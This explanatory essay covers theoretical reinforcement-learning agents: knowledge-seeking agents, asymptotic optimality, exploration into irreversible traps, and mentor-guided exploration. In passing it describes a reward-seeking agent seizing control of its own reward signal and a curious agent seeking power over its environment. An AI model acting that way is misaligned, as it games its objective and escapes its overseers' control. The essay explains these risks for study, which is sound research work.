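The humans Yudkowsky describes want novelty along with many other things. Researchers have also studied agents whose only goal is to gain information. Laurent Orseau introduced one in his 2011 paper *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. He based it partly on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal reward-seeker. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives simpler ones a higher prior probability, and plans to get the most reward. Orseau kept this kind of reasoning but replaced the goal of reward with that of exploring the world as fully as possible.

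In an interview with MIRI, a research institute in California, Orseau said that for an agent that explores for its own sake, "exploration is exploitation". The explore-exploit dilemma disappears because the agent has no other reward to lose by exploring. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same point. But the agent still has to choose between experiments, because time spent on one question isn't available for others.

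Orseau's first agent looked for observations to which it had given a low probability. It worked only in deterministic worlds, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Every surprise in such a world comes from ignorance, so seeking improbable observations is on average the same as seeking information gain. In a noisy world, the agent runs into the noisy-TV problem. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls this agent entropy-seeking and distinguishes it from information-seeking agents, which maximise expected information gain.

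In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) presented an information-seeking agent called KL-KSA. They proved that it doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. The agent also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

A knowledge-seeking agent avoids traps because it values learning rather than correct predictions. An agent that wanted only to predict correctly might jump into a pit where it would see the same darkness whatever it did, because its predictions would then be perfect. A knowledge-seeker would learn nothing in the pit, so it has a strong reason to stay out.

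A knowledge-seeking agent's long-run behavior depends on how much uncertainty it started with. Suppose it begins with about a million equally likely deterministic worlds, which is 20 bits of uncertainty, and each experiment rules out half of those that remain. After 20 experiments it knows which world it is in. Every action then has an expected information gain of zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another, unlike a person who longs for something new. It might stand still or walk in circles forever, depending on how its designer told it to break ties.

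If the agent considers the far larger class of all computable worlds, it may never be completely certain which one it is in, because it can't rule out in advance that a world will look ordinary for a trillion steps and then change. If its initial uncertainty is finite, the information it expects to gain must still shrink over time, but it doesn't have to reach zero. An agent with no other goal will act to gain a billionth of a bit if every alternative offers less.

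Orseau thinks knowledge-seekers have an important advantage over reward-seekers. A reward-seeker might take control of its reward signal and set it to the maximum, but a knowledge-seeker can't fake knowledge this way, because it already knows whatever it would plant in its environment. He suggests that knowledge may be the only substantial goal that can't be faked this way.

A knowledge-seeker can still be harmful, since experiments need resources. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that an agent may seek power out of curiosity as well as for reward. Its drive to keep control over an uncertain environment can lead to the same power-seeking as a plan to secure future reward.

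KL-KSA is still an ordinary planner that values information as an end in itself, and it has no separate policy for exploring. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats knowledge-seeking as one of a broad class of utility functions that an AIXI-like agent could maximise.

### Why a general guarantee requires trying everything

An agent may also have to explore forever because its designer wants a guarantee that it will perform well in any world. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this guarantee. Let V^π(h) be the expected reward of policy π after history h, as a discounted average between 0 and 1, and let V*(h) be the highest value any policy could achieve after h.

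- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, V*(h) − V^π(h) shrinks to zero with probability 1.
- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over all rounds so far shrinks to zero.

In a two-armed bandit, a UCB agent meets the weak condition but not the strong one. It never stops trying the worse arm, but the share of rounds in which it does so approaches zero.

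Both conditions compare the agent only with what is still possible, so an agent that has fallen into a pit is optimal if no agent could do better from the bottom. Even so, Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent could meet the strong condition in their setting, where policies don't choose at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) later presented Inq, an agent that explores at random times and meets the strong condition as long as its horizon is bounded.

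The Bayesian planner doesn't meet either condition in general, because it may stop exploring for good. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount of 0.9. Button 0 always pays 1/2. Button 1 pays nothing until some unknown round and 1 in every round after that, or it may never pay at all. The agent gives "never" a probability of 1/2 and spreads the rest over the possible starting rounds, with earlier ones more likely. It has a 1-in-4 chance of finding that button 1 pays straight away, so one try is worth

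0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for always pressing button 0. But suppose the agent tries button 1 in round 100 and gets nothing. The probability of "never" is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 = 0.455.

The agent does better if it presses button 0 from then on, accepting a chance of about 1% that it is missing out on twice its current reward.

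An asymptotically optimal agent can't accept that chance, because its guarantee must hold in every computable world. Suppose it tries some button exactly 50 times and never again. There is a computable world that matches all of its experience but where a 51st press would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent would behave the same way in that world, so it would never press the button a 51st time and would always fall short of the best policy.

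The argument applies to whole plans as well as single buttons. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a recognisable situation keeps coming up, a strongly optimal agent must carry out every computable plan from it infinitely often, for any number of steps. Exploring at random with a fading probability may not be enough, because an agent that explores with probability 1/t in round t can miss opportunities that appear less and less often.

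### What happens when the world contains traps

An agent that tries everything will try things that could destroy it. Suppose one plan has a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried. The agent has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand tries and about a 1-in-22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand. With infinitely many tries, the chance of survival is zero.

The agent can avoid destruction only if the dangerous plan stops being available. Cohen and colleagues' result is that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. They call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated", because they reason that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power before it became unable to do so.

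The theorem assumes that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. It also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that keeps rewards close to the maximum forever, because an agent that had found one could safely stop looking for anything better. Finally, destruction must be accessible, which requires that a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some plan of fixed length has at least a fixed chance of causing destruction. For weakly optimal agents, that situation must make up a lasting share of all rounds.

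The word "incapacitated" is stronger than the proof supports. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that destruction could become inaccessible for odd reasons that leave the agent as capable as before. An agent in an unusually safe world might lose the ability to destroy itself without losing anything it needs.

The theorem also puts no limit on how long the agent might survive. If an agent tried the dangerous plan only in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it would still try it infinitely often, but its chance of survival wouldn't fall below one half until round 10⁶⁹³. A designer who needs a machine to work for twenty years therefore needs to know how soon and how often it will take such risks.

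The paper's title mentions curiosity, but the agents it covers don't have to value exploration for its own sake. Inq, BayesExp and a general form of Thompson sampling all aim at reward, though BayesExp explores like a knowledge-seeker whenever it expects to learn enough. They never stop exploring because they have to do well in every computable world, including very unlikely ones. The Bayesian planner can decide that an experiment is too dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he never tried it even though he could never rule it out.

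Researchers in reinforcement learning often avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. That assumption is reasonable for a video game that restarts, but not for a helicopter, which a crash can destroy.

### Exploring under a mentor's guidance

In a forum post about the paper, Cohen concludes that an agent shouldn't explore at all, and should have a person or some other trusted entity do it instead. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee to work this way. It resembles the engineer's switch between an explorer and an exploiter, except that exploring means handing the choice to a mentor. Mentee does this more often when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. When it makes the choice itself, it takes the action with the highest expected reward, given its beliefs.

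Mentee starts with finite uncertainty about the world and about the mentor. If it kept asking with more than some fixed probability, it would have to gain an infinite amount of information, which is impossible, so the probability of asking falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor if its horizon is bounded and the mentor's true policy is among those Mentee considers possible.

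The test of Mentee used a 10 × 10 grid with walls, machines that dispensed rewards, and traps that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 in every later round. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help in about 7% of steps. The test was small, and unlike its mentor, real advisers don't know where all the traps are.

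Mentee isn't guaranteed to find the best possible policy. It can outperform its mentor by planning better with what it has learned, but it doesn't try unfamiliar actions just to learn what they do. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but it could still fall into a trap while exploiting if it wrongly predicted that an action was safe.

Cohen and colleagues list other approaches, such as practising in a simulator or taking only actions that probably allow a return to the present state. A mentor who recognises danger can also block a bad action just before the agent takes it. Cohen and colleagues think blocking would be better than Mentee where it works, but in a complicated world a mentor may avoid a dangerous plan only because it is unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger in time to stop the agent.

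In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) model an agent whose only objective is to avoid catastrophe. Its payoff in each round is the probability of getting through that round without one, and it tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. Maximising the product is much harder than keeping average losses low, because small risks accumulate, as they did with the 1-in-1,000 plan.

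They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable, the agent can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking in a shrinking share of rounds. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), explains that this standard requires total regret to approach zero as the planned number of rounds increases. Ordinary bandit rules only need their average regret per round to fall to zero, even though their total regret keeps growing.
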